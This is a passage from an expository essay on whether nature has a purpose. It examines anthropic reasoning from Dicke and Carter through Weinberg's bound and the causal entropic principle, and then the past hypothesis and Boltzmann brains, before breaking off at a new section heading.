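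These results suggest that purpose-based explanations come easily to people and that rejecting them takes effort. They don't show that the tendency is innate, because adults everywhere have spent their lives among tools and other people, which do have purposes. Some hurried participants may also have accepted "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" because animals do breathe the oxygen, without considering whether that is why trees produce it.

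Even if a bias fully explains why people believe that nature has a purpose, the belief could still be true. Someone with a phobia may think every dog is dangerous and be right about some of them. But the bias affects how much the impression of purpose counts as evidence. If people are about as likely to see purpose in nature whether or not it is there, their seeing it is little evidence either way. This doesn't affect arguments for cosmic purpose that don't rely on that impression.

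## What does the anthropic principle explain?

People who think the universe exists for the sake of observers sometimes appeal to the anthropic principle. Physicists use this name for several claims. The most modest of them began as an objection to a theory of gravity and had nothing to do with purpose.

### Dicke's reply to Dirac

In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that several enormous numbers in physics are about the same size. For example, by modern figures, light could have travelled about 1.3 × 10²⁶ metres since the Big Bang, which is 2.5 × 10³⁶ times the radius of a hydrogen atom. The electric force pushing two protons apart is 1.2 × 10³⁶ times as strong as the gravity pulling them together. The two ratios differ by only a factor of two, although the age of the universe has no obvious connection with the forces between protons.

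The distance that light could have travelled grows as the universe ages. In standard physics the ratio of the forces stays the same, so the match is temporary. Dirac thought the match too improbable to be luck. He proposed that it holds at all times, which requires gravity to weaken as the universe ages. Gravity would have been twice as strong when the universe was half its present age.

Robert Dicke replied to Dirac in 1961 that physicists do not observe the universe at a random time in its history. He wrote that "carbon is required to make physicists". Stars make carbon and scatter it when they die, so no physicist could exist until some stars had burned out. Physicists also need warmth from a star that is still burning. They can therefore measure the age of the universe only when it is roughly as old as a star can get.

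A star's lifetime depends on the same forces that appear in Dirac's coincidence. Stronger gravity squeezes a star harder, so the star burns its fuel faster. To within a few powers of ten, the lifetime of a star like the Sun is the time light takes to travel the radius of an atom, multiplied by the ratio of the electric force to gravity. That is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds times 1.2 × 10³⁶, or about seven billion years. The Sun will burn for about ten billion years in total.

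So Dirac's coincidence amounts to the universe being about as old as a Sun-like star gets. When the universe was a million years old, light could have travelled only 1.8 × 10³² times the radius of an atom. In 100 trillion years, when even the smallest stars have gone out, the ratio will be about 1.8 × 10⁴⁰. Nobody could have been alive to notice the mismatch at the earlier time, and probably nobody will be at the later one. The match doesn't have to be close, though, because small red stars burn for trillions of years, and observers near one could live when the two ratios differ by a factor of a thousand.

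Dicke's argument showed that the coincidence was no evidence for Dirac's proposal, but it left open whether gravity was changing. Measurements of the Moon's orbit have since ruled out a change as fast as the one Dirac proposed.

### The fishing net

Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, compares Dicke's point to a lesson about fishing. If the holes in a net let through fish shorter than six inches, a catch without any such fish is poor evidence that the sea contains none, because the catch would look the same either way.

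Earman then restates the argument with probabilities. Let C be the coincidence, and L the fact that life such as ours exists now. At first sight C strongly favours Dirac, because it is certain if Dirac's theory is true and improbable if the standard Big Bang theory is true. But L is evidence too, and an assessment should use all the evidence. For any theory T,

P(C and L | T) = P(C | L and T) × P(L | T),

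where the vertical bar means "given".

Dicke's physics shows that P(C | L and T) is close to 1 on both theories. Suppose that in the standard theory the coincidence holds for only a thousandth of the universe's history. Someone who ignored L would think C favoured Dirac's theory by a thousand to one, but C favours neither theory once L is included.

This leaves P(L | T), which Earman says people tend to neglect. If one theory makes life more probable than another does, the existence of life is evidence for that theory. His example is the now-abandoned steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter keeps appearing. The timescale of cosmic expansion is close to the age of a typical star, which counts against the steady-state theory because it would be a surprise in a steady-state universe but not after a Big Bang. But we could expect a steady-state universe to contain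 many places suitable for life, and this might cancel the disadvantage.

Dicke's argument works without observers. Earman points out that it would work equally well with lifeless planets that have carbon chemistry, because they too exist only after some stars have died and while others still burn.

### Carter's principles and stronger ones

Brandon Carter, who later proposed the hard steps in evolution, introduced the term "anthropic principle" in a 1974 paper. According to his weak principle, we must interpret what we see knowing that our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Location includes time as well as place, so Dicke's argument is an example of this principle.

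In his strong principle, Carter held that the universe as a whole, along with its basic constants, must "admit the creation of observers within it at some stage".

The word "must" in the strong principle is ambiguous. Someone who sees a wet street may say that it must have rained, without thinking that the rain was inevitable. In this sense the strong principle is plainly true, because we exist and so the universe must allow observers. In the other sense, a universe that could not contain observers could not exist. Earman reports that Carter explicitly rejected this second reading. Even the second reading wouldn't guarantee observers, since Carter's wording only requires that the universe allow them.

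John Barrow and Frank Tipler wrote the best-known book on the subject, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Their weak principle is that the values we observe for physical quantities are not all equally probable, because there must be places where carbon-based life can evolve and the universe must be old enough for it to have done so. Their strong principle is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage.

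Tipler had gone further in 1982, when he wrote that intelligent life must evolve somewhere in any physically realistic universe. This is close to the sixth step of the argument about observers, but it is stated as a principle, not derived from entropy or evolution. Barrow and Tipler also discussed Wheeler's participatory version and added a "final anthropic principle", which holds that intelligent information processing must come into existence and will then never die out. They argued that if life dies out before it affects the universe on a large scale, it is hard to see why it had to appear at all.

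That argument already assumes that life had to appear. Earman adds that no observation could establish the final principle. If life did last forever, this would confirm that it lasts, but not that it had to. Egan's calculation that the free energy in any region is finite suggests that life won't last forever. Martin Gardner ridiculed the final principle in his review of the book.

Another weakness of the strong principle is that it claims an explanation exists without giving one. *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles* (Roush, 2003) illustrates this with an example. Suppose that a Nazi once spun a roulette wheel to decide whether to shoot your father, and only one result would have saved him. The wheel stopped there, and you were later born. If you conclude that you were "meant to be", you have claimed that the result has an explanation, but you haven't said what it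 is. The physicist Steven Weinberg told Roush that the weak principle is common sense and the strong principle is nonsense.

### From observers to conditions

The weak anthropic principle lets us infer from the existence of observers that the conditions they need are present. Given that we exist, the universe must be old enough for stars to have made carbon. It doesn't follow that a universe with old stars and carbon had to produce us. Like an energy gradient, these conditions can be necessary for observers without being sufficient.

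If there are observers, the probability that the conditions necessary for them hold is 1, but given those conditions, the probability that there are observers could be 99% or one in a trillion. The argument from an indifferent universe works only if this second probability is high, and the weak anthropic principle gives no information about it.

In 1973 Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking argued that only a universe that looks the same in every direction would form galaxies, and that intelligent life probably needs galaxies. Their famous answer to why the universe looks this way was "because we are here", which makes the inference easy to misread.

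Roush accepts that we can infer the universe's uniformity from our existence, but denies that our existence explains it. We can work out the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, green plants help explain why we can live here, but our need for oxygen doesn't explain why there are plants nearby.

Some critics thought Dicke had explained the past by the future, using human existence to account for the age of the universe. Earman replies that Dicke was removing a reason to be surprised by the coincidence, not explaining it in this sense, and that nothing in Dicke's argument suggests teleology.

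### Is the weak principle a tautology?

Earman found it hard to see the published versions of the weak principle as anything stronger than a tautology. They seem to amount to the claim that we can't observe a time or place in which we could not exist.

That claim is false, according to Roush, so it can't be a tautology. Telescopes collect light emitted billions of years before anyone could have lived. Carter had written that the conditions for our presence *must* restrict what we can expect to observe. Roush says instead that they *may* restrict what we observe, which makes the principle a warning about a possible bias that people can sometimes correct. Dicke's objection worked because Dirac had looked only at the present epoch. In his reply to Dicke, Dirac suggested a way to test how the ratio behaved at other times, which would have avoided the problem.

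It is a tautology that human beings must be possible since they exist, but Dicke's argument also relies on how stars make carbon and how long they burn. Earman agrees that the argument's content comes from this physics, and treats the anthropic principle itself as a special case of an ordinary rule for weighing evidence.

Earman and Roush disagree more about Copernicus. Carter presented his principle as a correction to the "Copernican" habit of assuming that our position can't be special in any way. Earman calls the contrast a rhetorical flourish. Roush considers the weak principle an instance of Copernicus's reasoning. People believed that the heavens turned because they could see them turning. Copernicus answered that the heavens would look the same if the Earth were turning instead, just as everything outside a ship on a calm sea seems to move past the people on board. So what people saw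 wasn't evidence that the heavens moved. Like Dicke, Copernicus had found a bias that came from the observers' situation.

On this view, our position is unrepresentative rather than privileged. Roush also uses this view to answer the joke that physicists might as well have a cockroach principle, since cockroaches need the same physical conditions as we do. Roush replies that cockroaches don't do physics. If they started gathering evidence for cosmological theories, we would have to consider their biases too.

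### The firing squad

Some people use the weak anthropic principle to dismiss fine-tuning, the dependence of life on constants or initial conditions within a narrow range. They say that if the constants had not allowed life, nobody would be here to notice, so there is nothing to explain.

The philosopher John Leslie answered with a story about a firing squad. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner wouldn't be around to think about it if they hadn't missed, but he is still entitled to ask why they did. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, the probability that all fifty miss is 10⁻⁵⁰. If they had agreed to spare him, that probability would be close to 1. His survival is therefore extremely strong evidence that they meant to miss.

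Earman tells a similar story about Harry, whose car skids over the edge of a cliff, and who wakes up between clean sheets with no broken bones. Harry shouldn't be surprised that he doesn't see his own mangled body, because if it were mangled he couldn't see anything, but he has every right to be surprised that it isn't mangled.

The probability formula shows how these cases differ from Dirac's. Dirac was trying to explain a coincidence that is almost guaranteed once there is life. In the prisoner's case, the fact to be explained is that he is alive, and the rival theories give that fact very different probabilities. He is certain to be alive given that he is alive, but this does not help him choose between the theories.

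His survival would be less puzzling if there were a vast number of executions. Out of 10⁵² prisoners, about a hundred would survive by accident, and each would find himself alive. Similarly, if enough universes, or regions of one universe, have different constants, some will probably allow life, and observers will find themselves only in those.

The weak anthropic principle can explain what we observe only if conditions vary, so that some allow observers and others don't. Dicke didn't need other universes for this, because the history of our own includes times with observers and times without them. The constants seem to be the same everywhere we have looked, so to apply the weak principle to them, physicists have to suppose that they vary somewhere we haven't observed.

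Earman concludes that anthropic reasoning can relieve puzzlement about the constants, but only if there are independent reasons to believe in other regions where the constants differ. Suppose instead that there is only one universe and its constants were chosen at random. We could exist only if they fell within a narrow range, but that wouldn't explain why they did. Leslie thought that fine-tuning was itself evidence for either design or many universes, while other philosophers have objected that inferring many universes from fine-tuning commits an inverse gambler's fallacy.

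Even if the other universes exist, part of the question remains unanswered. Roush imagines a new mother who asks her doctor why the top of her baby's head is soft. The doctor says that all babies have soft skulls. This reassures her that nothing is wrong with her baby, but she still doesn't know why any baby's skull is soft. A physical explanation of the constants would need a mechanism that makes universes, such as Smolin's black holes or eternal inflation, and observers play no part in either.

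Earman also doubts that we should always be puzzled by fine-tuning. He imagines a species of mud worm that is filled with wonder when it discovers that it couldn't survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently.

### Weinberg's bound

In 1987 Weinberg used a selection effect to predict the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, before anyone had measured it. He assumed that observers need galaxies. The energy density of empty space stays the same as the universe expands, while matter thins out, so a large positive constant would make the expansion accelerate before gravity could pull matter into galaxies. A large negative constant would make the universe collapse before galaxies could form.

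Weinberg found that the energy density of empty space has to lie between −1 and 550 times the present density of matter, as Bousso, Harnik and colleagues explain in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*. The upper limit depends on when galaxies formed. Weinberg used a time when cosmic distances were 5.5 times smaller than now, so matter was 5.5³, or about 166, times denser. The energy density of empty space could be a few times greater than the density of matter at that time without preventing galaxies from forming.

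In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The observed ratio is about 2.3. Particle physics had suggested a value at least 10⁵⁵ times larger. *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe* (Cline, Frey and Holder, 2007) says that no other approach had predicted the range before the discovery.

The observed value is still rather low in that range. Weinberg argued that zero is not a special value, so every value in such a narrow range should be equally likely before we account for observers. On that assumption, the chance that a positive ratio below 550 would be 2.3 or less is about 0.4%. Astronomers later found small galaxies from a time when distances were one-eleventh of what they are now, which raises the limit to about 5,000 and lowers the chance to about 0.05%.

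The limit also depends on the other constants. Galaxies grew from small density differences in the early universe, and the limit rises with the cube of the size of those differences. If they could be ten times larger, the limit would be a thousand times higher.

In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) estimated the share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars, instead of asking only whether galaxies form. They assumed that the number of observers is proportional to this share. The share peaks at about 27% for constants between a hundredth of the observed value and the observed value. It declines slowly for larger constants, falling below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times the observed value. This decline is too small to offset the greater number of possible large values. The median prediction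 is therefore 539 times the observed value, and the chance of a value as small as ours is 0.5%.

Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or more than this one constant must vary between universes. Their result remains uncertain, because computer simulations that Oh and colleagues published in 2022 gave a median of only 8 times the observed value, and a 12.9% chance of a value as small as ours. Sorini and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the direct effect of growing black holes, which could suppress more star formation in universes where the constant is large.

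The prior matters even more. The density of empty space varies as the fourth power of an underlying energy. If all values of that energy, rather than all values of the constant, were equally likely, the chance of a constant as small as ours would rise to 39%. Sorini and colleagues warn against choosing a prior because it gives this answer.

Recent papers still disagree about how to count observers. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) counts them by multiplying the number of protons in a universe by the number of stars per proton and the number of observers per star, and notes that the last number depends heavily on assumptions about habitability. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) calls a well-defined weighting by observers "hopeless" and returns to the question of whether intelligent life can exist at all.

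### Counting entropy instead of observers

Bousso and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the number of observers without defining them. Every observation uses free energy and so produces entropy. Their causal entropic principle weights each kind of universe in proportion to the entropy its matter produces.

The total entropy produced in an infinite universe would be infinite, so the calculation includes only the entropy produced inside a "causal diamond", the region that a signal sent from one place at the beginning could reach and from which a signal could still return before the end. This region is larger when the cosmological constant is smaller. If the constant is ten times smaller, the amount of matter inside multiplied by the time it stays there is ten times larger. This compensates for the rarity of small constants. If matter produced entropy at a steady rate, each order of magnitude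 of the constant would be equally likely.

The rate isn't steady. It peaked between about 2 and 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, following a burst of star formation. The most favoured constant is one for which the region contains the most matter at about that time, and as a rough guide this means an energy density of

0.006/t²,

where t is the time of the peak. In Planck units, which set the basic constants of physics to 1, three billion years is about 1.8 × 10⁶⁰. The formula then gives about 2 × 10⁻¹²³, while the observed density is 1.25 × 10⁻¹²³.

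The full calculation depends on the history of star formation, and Bousso and colleagues tried two models of it. The table gives the results as multiples of the observed value. The range in the last column is one standard deviation either side of the median.

| Star formation model | Median prediction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier peak, at 1.7 billion years | 4.5 | 0.3 to 46 |
| Later peak, at 2.8 billion years | 1.7 | 0.2 to 11 |

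In both cases the observed value is well within the range.

Most of the entropy comes from interstellar dust heated by stars. Dust absorbs about half of all starlight and re-emits the energy as infrared light, with more than 100 infrared photons for each photon of visible light. Stars and dust together produce about a million k of entropy for each proton or neutron in the universe. Light from matter falling into giant black holes carries somewhat less entropy, and light from exploding stars less than a tenth as much.

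Dust consists of heavy elements, so a universe like ours but without them would get only about a hundredth of the weight. This result does not depend on assuming that life needs heavy elements. Bousso and colleagues point out that the Earth, including its people, belongs to the same class of entropy producers as the dust, because it too is made of heavy elements, absorbs starlight and radiates in the infrared.

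### Later corrections

Cline and colleagues improved the model of star formation by calculating how star formation would change in universes with different constants. The observed value stayed within one standard deviation of the most likely value. The prediction also depended much less than Weinberg's on density differences in the early universe.

A more serious difficulty is that the original calculation assumes matter is spread evenly, so that expansion eventually empties the region. Phillips and Albrecht (2009), in *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Λ*, note that gravity holds clusters of galaxies together, so a region centred on one will always contain some matter, perhaps including a giant black hole. A black hole of ten million solar masses takes about 10⁸⁶ years to evaporate, and its radiation carries away about 10⁹¹ k of entropy, compared with only about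 10⁸⁶ k produced by all the stars in the region. The prediction may survive or change dramatically, depending on how one treats evaporation and averages over possible regions.

The principle also leaves out the entropy of black holes themselves, because it seems irrelevant to observers. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026) calculate in *How greedy is the Universe?* that including this entropy would increase the weight by a factor of about 10¹⁶, and that nearly all of the weight would then come from black holes instead of dust.

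The predicted constant might not change much, because it depends on when entropy production peaks, not on how high the peak is. In the main model of Izaurieta and colleagues, black holes gained entropy fastest about five billion years after the Big Bang. Putting this time into the rough formula gives about 7 × 10⁻¹²⁴, a little over half the observed value. But the weight would no longer be a plausible guide to observers, since a universe full of black holes would be a bad place for observers.

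*A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) confirms that starlight reprocessed by dust is the largest source of entropy from matter since the early universe became transparent. Physicists still use causal regions to compare universes, though not always by their entropy. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), which considers different amounts of dark matter, counts protons and neutrons instead. It assumes that each of them yields about the same number of observers within a certain range of conditions, and describes those conditions as speculative.

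### Why the entropy proxy involves no purpose

The causal entropic principle uses entropy production to estimate the number of observers, much as a city planner might use electricity consumption to estimate how many people live in a street. The planner's estimate could be good even if most of the electricity went to fridges, and it wouldn't mean that the street used electricity in order to have residents. Similarly, most of the entropy comes from dust, which doesn't observe anything.

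The method also doesn't measure how likely observers are. If one kind of universe produces three times as much entropy as another, it gets three times the weight. The average number of observers per unit of entropy could be a billion or a billionth without changing this ratio, because it is assumed to be the same in every universe and cancels out. The calculation could therefore predict the constant perfectly even if life were so rare that most universes like ours had none. The same is true of the estimate by Sorini and colleagues, which assumes that the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars.

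Bousso and colleagues describe their principle as favouring values for which entropy production is greatest. They mean that a typical observer is more likely to live in a universe that produces a lot of entropy. The word "favouring" may suggest a purpose, but no force pushes any universe towards producing more entropy, and the entropy it produces doesn't affect its constants.

Our own universe does not produce entropy as fast as it could either. According to Izaurieta and colleagues, a gas cloud of 100,000 solar masses yields about 10⁸⁷ k of entropy if it collapses into a black hole, but only about 3 × 10⁷⁰ k over ten billion years if it forms stars. Such clouds nearly always form stars. In the period the researchers studied, from about 0.4 to 1.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the universe produced entropy at less than a thousandth of the fastest rate that gravity and gas dynamics would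 have allowed.

They add that the supposed goal depends on which entropy one counts. Among ordinary matter, dust heated by stars produces the most. If black holes count, they produce far more than the dust. If the cosmic horizon counts too, the expansion of space produces more than both, and a universe that existed to produce entropy would hardly need stars, let alone observers.

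## Can the existence of observers explain the low entropy of the early universe?

Stars, planets and living things depend on the universe having begun with very low entropy. Some physicists have tried to explain this low entropy by pointing out that nobody could live in a universe at equilibrium. This reverses the argument from an indifferent universe, which uses entropy to explain observers.

### Why observers need rising entropy

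A footprint on a beach is a simple kind of memory. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) use this example, and the craters on the Moon, in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. The walker's foot pushes sand aside, and friction between the grains turns the energy of their motion into heat. Without this loss, the grains would keep moving and the print wouldn't last. We can read the print as a record only because we assume the beach was smooth beforehand.

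Footprints are evidence of past walks but not of future ones. Wolpert and colleagues argue that all known reliable records of the past get this asymmetry from the second law. They assume human memory does too, though nobody knows in detail how.

Using records also takes energy. An observer with limited memory must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasing one bit gives off at least kT log 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Brains and muscles give off far more. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert, 2024) describes thinking beings as dissipative systems, which can perceive and reason only while entropy is rising.

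### The past hypothesis

Observers therefore need entropy to have been lower in the past, but the basic laws of physics don't guarantee that it was. Counting microstates explains why a half-melted ice cube in warm water will probably keep melting. Because the laws work equally well in reverse, the same counting implies that the cube was probably smaller a few minutes ago. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) traces this objection to Josef Loschmidt, who put it to Boltzmann in the 1870s. Dogramaci (2026) points out in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future* that, applied to the whole world, this reasoning would mean that fossils did not come from living dinosaurs.

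Most physicists and philosophers avoid this conclusion by postulating that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this postulate the past hypothesis. If we count only the microstates that could have developed from such a beginning, the ice cube was probably larger in the past, and the dinosaurs existed.

Dogramaci argues that we have no principled reason to believe the past hypothesis if the laws are symmetric in time. He considers a rival from *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), on which we live in a "Boltzmann bubble", a small orderly region that recently fluctuated out of equilibrium. The bubble could be several centuries old, which would make our laboratory records accurate. This rival is designed to predict our present evidence as well as the past hypothesis does, so we would need another reason to prefer the past hypothesis,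 such as its simplicity.

Dogramaci replies that a "future hypothesis" would be just as simple. It says that entropy will be equally low as far in the future as the Big Bang is in the past, which implies that omelettes will turn back into eggs. He suggests that laws that distinguish past from future may be the only solution, but finds it odd to reach a conclusion about physics just by rejecting scepticism. Some quantum theories have such laws, because superpositions collapse at random in one direction of time. Albert thinks that even these theories need the past hypothesis, and Muciño Gómez (2026), in *Topics on Foundations of Physics*, found that the theories could not really do what Albert had hoped.

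### Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis

In the 1890s Boltzmann proposed that the universe began with low entropy, and he also proposed an alternative that needed no special beginning. He was answering Ernst Zermelo, who had pointed out that a mechanical system confined to a limited range of states eventually returns very close to its starting state, so its entropy can't rise forever.

Boltzmann credited the alternative to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". On this view, the universe is enormous and almost entirely at equilibrium. Random motion sometimes lowers the entropy of a region, and in a large enough universe this will happen somewhere to a region the size of our galaxy. Nobody can live in the regions at equilibrium, so we should expect to find ourselves in one of the rare low-entropy regions.

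Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls Boltzmann's argument arguably the first use of the anthropic principle in modern science. The argument meets the condition that made Dicke's version of the weak principle work, because some parts of Boltzmann's universe allow observers and others don't.

It also offers an explanation of why the past differs from the future. During a fluctuation, entropy first falls and then rises. Boltzmann suggested that living beings on either side of the minimum would call the direction of lower entropy "the past", just as people in Britain and Australia both call the direction of the Earth's centre "down". As *The Thermodynamic Arrow* explains, this accounts for a local difference between past and future in a universe that has none on a larger scale.

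### Why a brain is likelier than a galaxy

The probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy, ΔS:

P ∝ e^(−ΔS/k).

Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that if observers exist only because of fluctuations, as Boltzmann's idea implies, nearly all of them should live in the smallest fluctuations that can contain an observer. Richard Feynman later added that if our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new, but astronomers keep finding more galaxies instead.

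The smallest such fluctuation might be a single brain with false memories, surrounded by equilibrium. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Carroll estimates how much entropy would have to drop to form one in the very distant future, when space may contain only radiation barely above absolute zero. Each particle of radiation has an energy of about kT and an entropy of about k, so making an object of mass M uses up roughly Mc²/kT particles and lowers the entropy by about k for each. For a minimal brain with 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter, the drop is around 10⁶⁶ k.

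The stars and gas of a galaxy like ours weigh roughly 10⁴⁴ times as much as the brain, so by the same formula a galaxy requires an entropy drop of about 10¹¹⁰ k. The brain is therefore more likely than the galaxy by a factor of about e^(10¹¹⁰). A galaxy could contain many observers, but even 10¹⁰⁰ of them would not noticeably change this factor.

Carroll argues that evolution is an easier route to a brain than chance collisions only in a universe whose entropy is already low. Evolution needs a planet with a supply of usable energy. In a universe at equilibrium, a fluctuation would have to produce the planet and its energy source first, which is far less likely than producing a brain directly.

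### More order than observers need

Roger Penrose estimated that the universe's initial state was special to one part in 10^(10¹²³). If all 10⁸⁰ or so protons and neutrons in the observable universe were in one black hole, its mass would be about 8 × 10²² Suns, and its entropy, which grows with the square of the mass, would be about 10¹²³ k. A state with entropy S has e^(S/k) microstates, so the black hole would have about e^(10¹²³). Penrose used base 10 instead of e, which makes little difference at this scale. The early universe had an entropy of perhaps 10⁹⁰ k at most, so its microstates were about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the total.

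A fluctuation that made only our galaxy would have a probability of roughly one in 10^(10¹¹⁰). Penrose's exponent is ten trillion times larger. Observers on Earth need the Sun and may need a galaxy to supply heavy elements, but they don't need billions of other galaxies to have formed from smooth gas.

Dicke could explain his coincidence by selection because it was almost certain to hold wherever there was life. Observers require a past with lower entropy, but their existence doesn't explain how low the entropy of the early universe was. If the initial microstate were a random draw, almost none of the draws that led to observers would have had entropy as low as our early universe had.

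Penrose's figure depends on treating all the microstates as equally likely, and nobody knows whether the universe began with anything like a random draw. Penrose considered a law that would force the universe to begin in a special state. Such a law could explain the low entropy without any reference to observers.

### Can you believe that you are a Boltzmann brain?

Modern cosmology has revived Boltzmann's problem. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, space may stay slightly above absolute zero forever and go on fluctuating. Carroll compares two universes that have the same Big Bang and each contain at most about 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. One lasts about as long as ours has so far and almost certainly contains no Boltzmann brains, while the other lasts about e^(10¹²²) seconds and contains about e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains.

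Our universe may not be of the second kind. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that the final quantum state would never change, so nothing in it would fluctuate. Empty space might also decay into a different state before any brains formed.

Carroll argues that we can't dismiss the idea of a universe full of Boltzmann brains just by saying that we are evidently not Boltzmann brains. A scientist may look at the radiation left over from the Big Bang, look again a few seconds later and find it still there. But in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers who remembered doing this would have false memories of it.

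Carroll objects that such a theory is "cognitively unstable". If it is true, our knowledge of physics probably came from random fluctuations in our brains, so we have no reason to believe the physics that led us to the theory. The theory could be true, but nobody could be justified in believing it. Carroll therefore recommends giving such theories a prior probability of almost zero.

Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill that you think is aspirin, and then read on the bottle that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you should doubt your eyes, but then you seem to have no reason to believe the label.

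Elga resolves this by asking how likely you were to see that text on each hypothesis, which gives a stable answer in both of the following cases. If only the drug could have made you see it, you should conclude that you took the drug, even though you no longer trust your reading. If the drug produces strings of 100 random characters, it would almost never produce a sensible label, so the label is strong evidence that you didn't take it.

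The second case suggests a reason to doubt that we are Boltzmann brains. Their experiences would vary enormously, and presumably few would be as coherent as ours. The strength of this reason depends on disputed rules for reasoning about which observer you are. If you should treat yourself as equally likely to be any observer with your evidence, you should doubt that you are an ordinary human in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, though you could still be an ordinary human in a smaller universe that has none.

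### Which evidence may we use?

Rovelli and Wolpert object to the choice of evidence in the argument for Boltzmann brains. The argument starts from the laws of physics and everything we can observe now, and concludes that our records of the past are probably false. But we learned those laws from experiments whose results we know only from records. If we trust the records, we have good evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains, and if we don't, we have lost our reason to believe the laws on which the argument depends.

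They compare this to a murder trial. One video shows Bob in John's house at the time of the killing, and Bob's fingerprints are on the gun. A second video shows a robber taking Bob's gun and shooting John. Someone who sees only the first video will reasonably but wrongly blame Bob.

Their reply doesn't rule out every fluctuation. If the entropy minimum came 500 years ago, all our laboratory records could still be accurate. Rovelli and Wolpert set this possibility aside because no data could confirm or refute it. They acknowledge that we trust the second law because of records whose reliability depends on that law, but consider this circularity harmless as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes good predictions.

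Wolpert, Scharnhorst and colleagues (2025) take no side between the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the past hypothesis. They treat entropy as a quantity that changes at random but tends to rise towards its maximum. Calculating its history requires specifying its value at one or more times. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis uses only the present value, and the past hypothesis uses only the value at the Big Bang. They argue that the two hypotheses are equally arbitrary in this respect, and that a careful reasoner should use both values, since we have evidence for both.

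If we use both, and entropy is now well below what we would expect so long after the Big Bang, then oddly it was probably a little higher in the very recent past, although much lower long before that. On this analysis, we can't determine from physics alone which values to use. The choice depends on which records we trust, which in turn depends on what we assumed before looking at them.

### A collaboration between opponents

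In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical solution. McQueen believes in an external physical world. Müller defends "Algorithmic Idealism", which holds that the basic facts are about "self states" (patterns that include a person's experiences and memories) and that the physical world emerges from them. In this view, the chance of moving from one self state to another depends on how well the new state continues the patterns in the old one. Roughly, a continuation is more likely if a short computer program could produce it.

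On this view, you can only ask what you will experience next, not whether you are an ordinary human or a Boltzmann brain, because both would contain the same self state. You should expect an ordinary afternoon rather than sudden disintegration in empty space, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because only the afternoon continues the pattern of your memories. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that the problem comes from lacking a good rule for learning from experience, and concludes that we shouldn't judge a cosmological theory by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts.

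McQueen objects that a self state includes unconscious information. An insect near the edge of a table may carry traces of the edge in its nervous system without being aware of it. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might likewise carry traces of the emptiness around it, making its disintegration predictable. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would be almost uncorrelated with their surroundings. McQueen also asks what the theory assigns probabilities to if it has no lasting selves. They agree that both points need more work and leave readers to decide who is right.

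If Müller is right, the number of Boltzmann brains is no longer evidence against Boltzmann's hypothesis. That still wouldn't explain why the early universe had such low entropy, because a fluctuation as large as the observable universe would remain far less likely than a smaller one that contained observers.

### Is low entropy a matter of perspective?

Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, suggests that the universe's initial microstate may not have been special. Entropy may seem to have been low in the past because of how we interact with the world, just as the sky seems to turn because we live on a rotating planet. Entropy depends on which large-scale quantities an interaction involves. A box of air has one entropy for a system that can change only its total volume, and another for a system with separate pistons for oxygen and nitrogen. Neither entropy is subjective, since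 each describes a real physical interaction.

Rovelli illustrates the idea with balls moving at random in a box. If we pick any moment and paint the balls then in the right half yellow, entropy is low at that moment and rises as the yellow balls spread out, relative to something that responds only to their average position. But the balls' arrangement was not special. Rovelli then imagines a small ball for every possible subset of the large ones, each responding only to its own subset. Relative to some of these small balls, entropy was low in the past. Rovelli adds a "mild" anthropic step, which is that creatures with memories can exist only as part of systems like these.

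Albert objected that nature has only a few basic forces, so real systems, unlike the small balls, can't interact in arbitrary ways. Rovelli replied that a few forces still allow countless kinds of interaction. Our eyes, for example, reduce the enormous variety of light waves to three colour signals.

Even if that reply works, Boltzmann's difficulty returns in another form. Suppose a hundred large balls are split evenly between the two halves at the chosen moment. Only one subset contains all fifty balls on the right and none on the left, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ contain exactly ten more balls from the right than from the left. If an excess of ten were enough for memory and life, and every subset were equally likely to be ours, we should expect an excess not much greater than ten. Only about one in 700 of the subsets with an excess of at least ten has an excess of twenty or more. Rovelli's proposal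 could explain why observers find that entropy was lower in the past, but it would need a further reason to explain why we find that it was so much lower than memory and life require.

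## Is there evidence that nature is biased toward life and mind?

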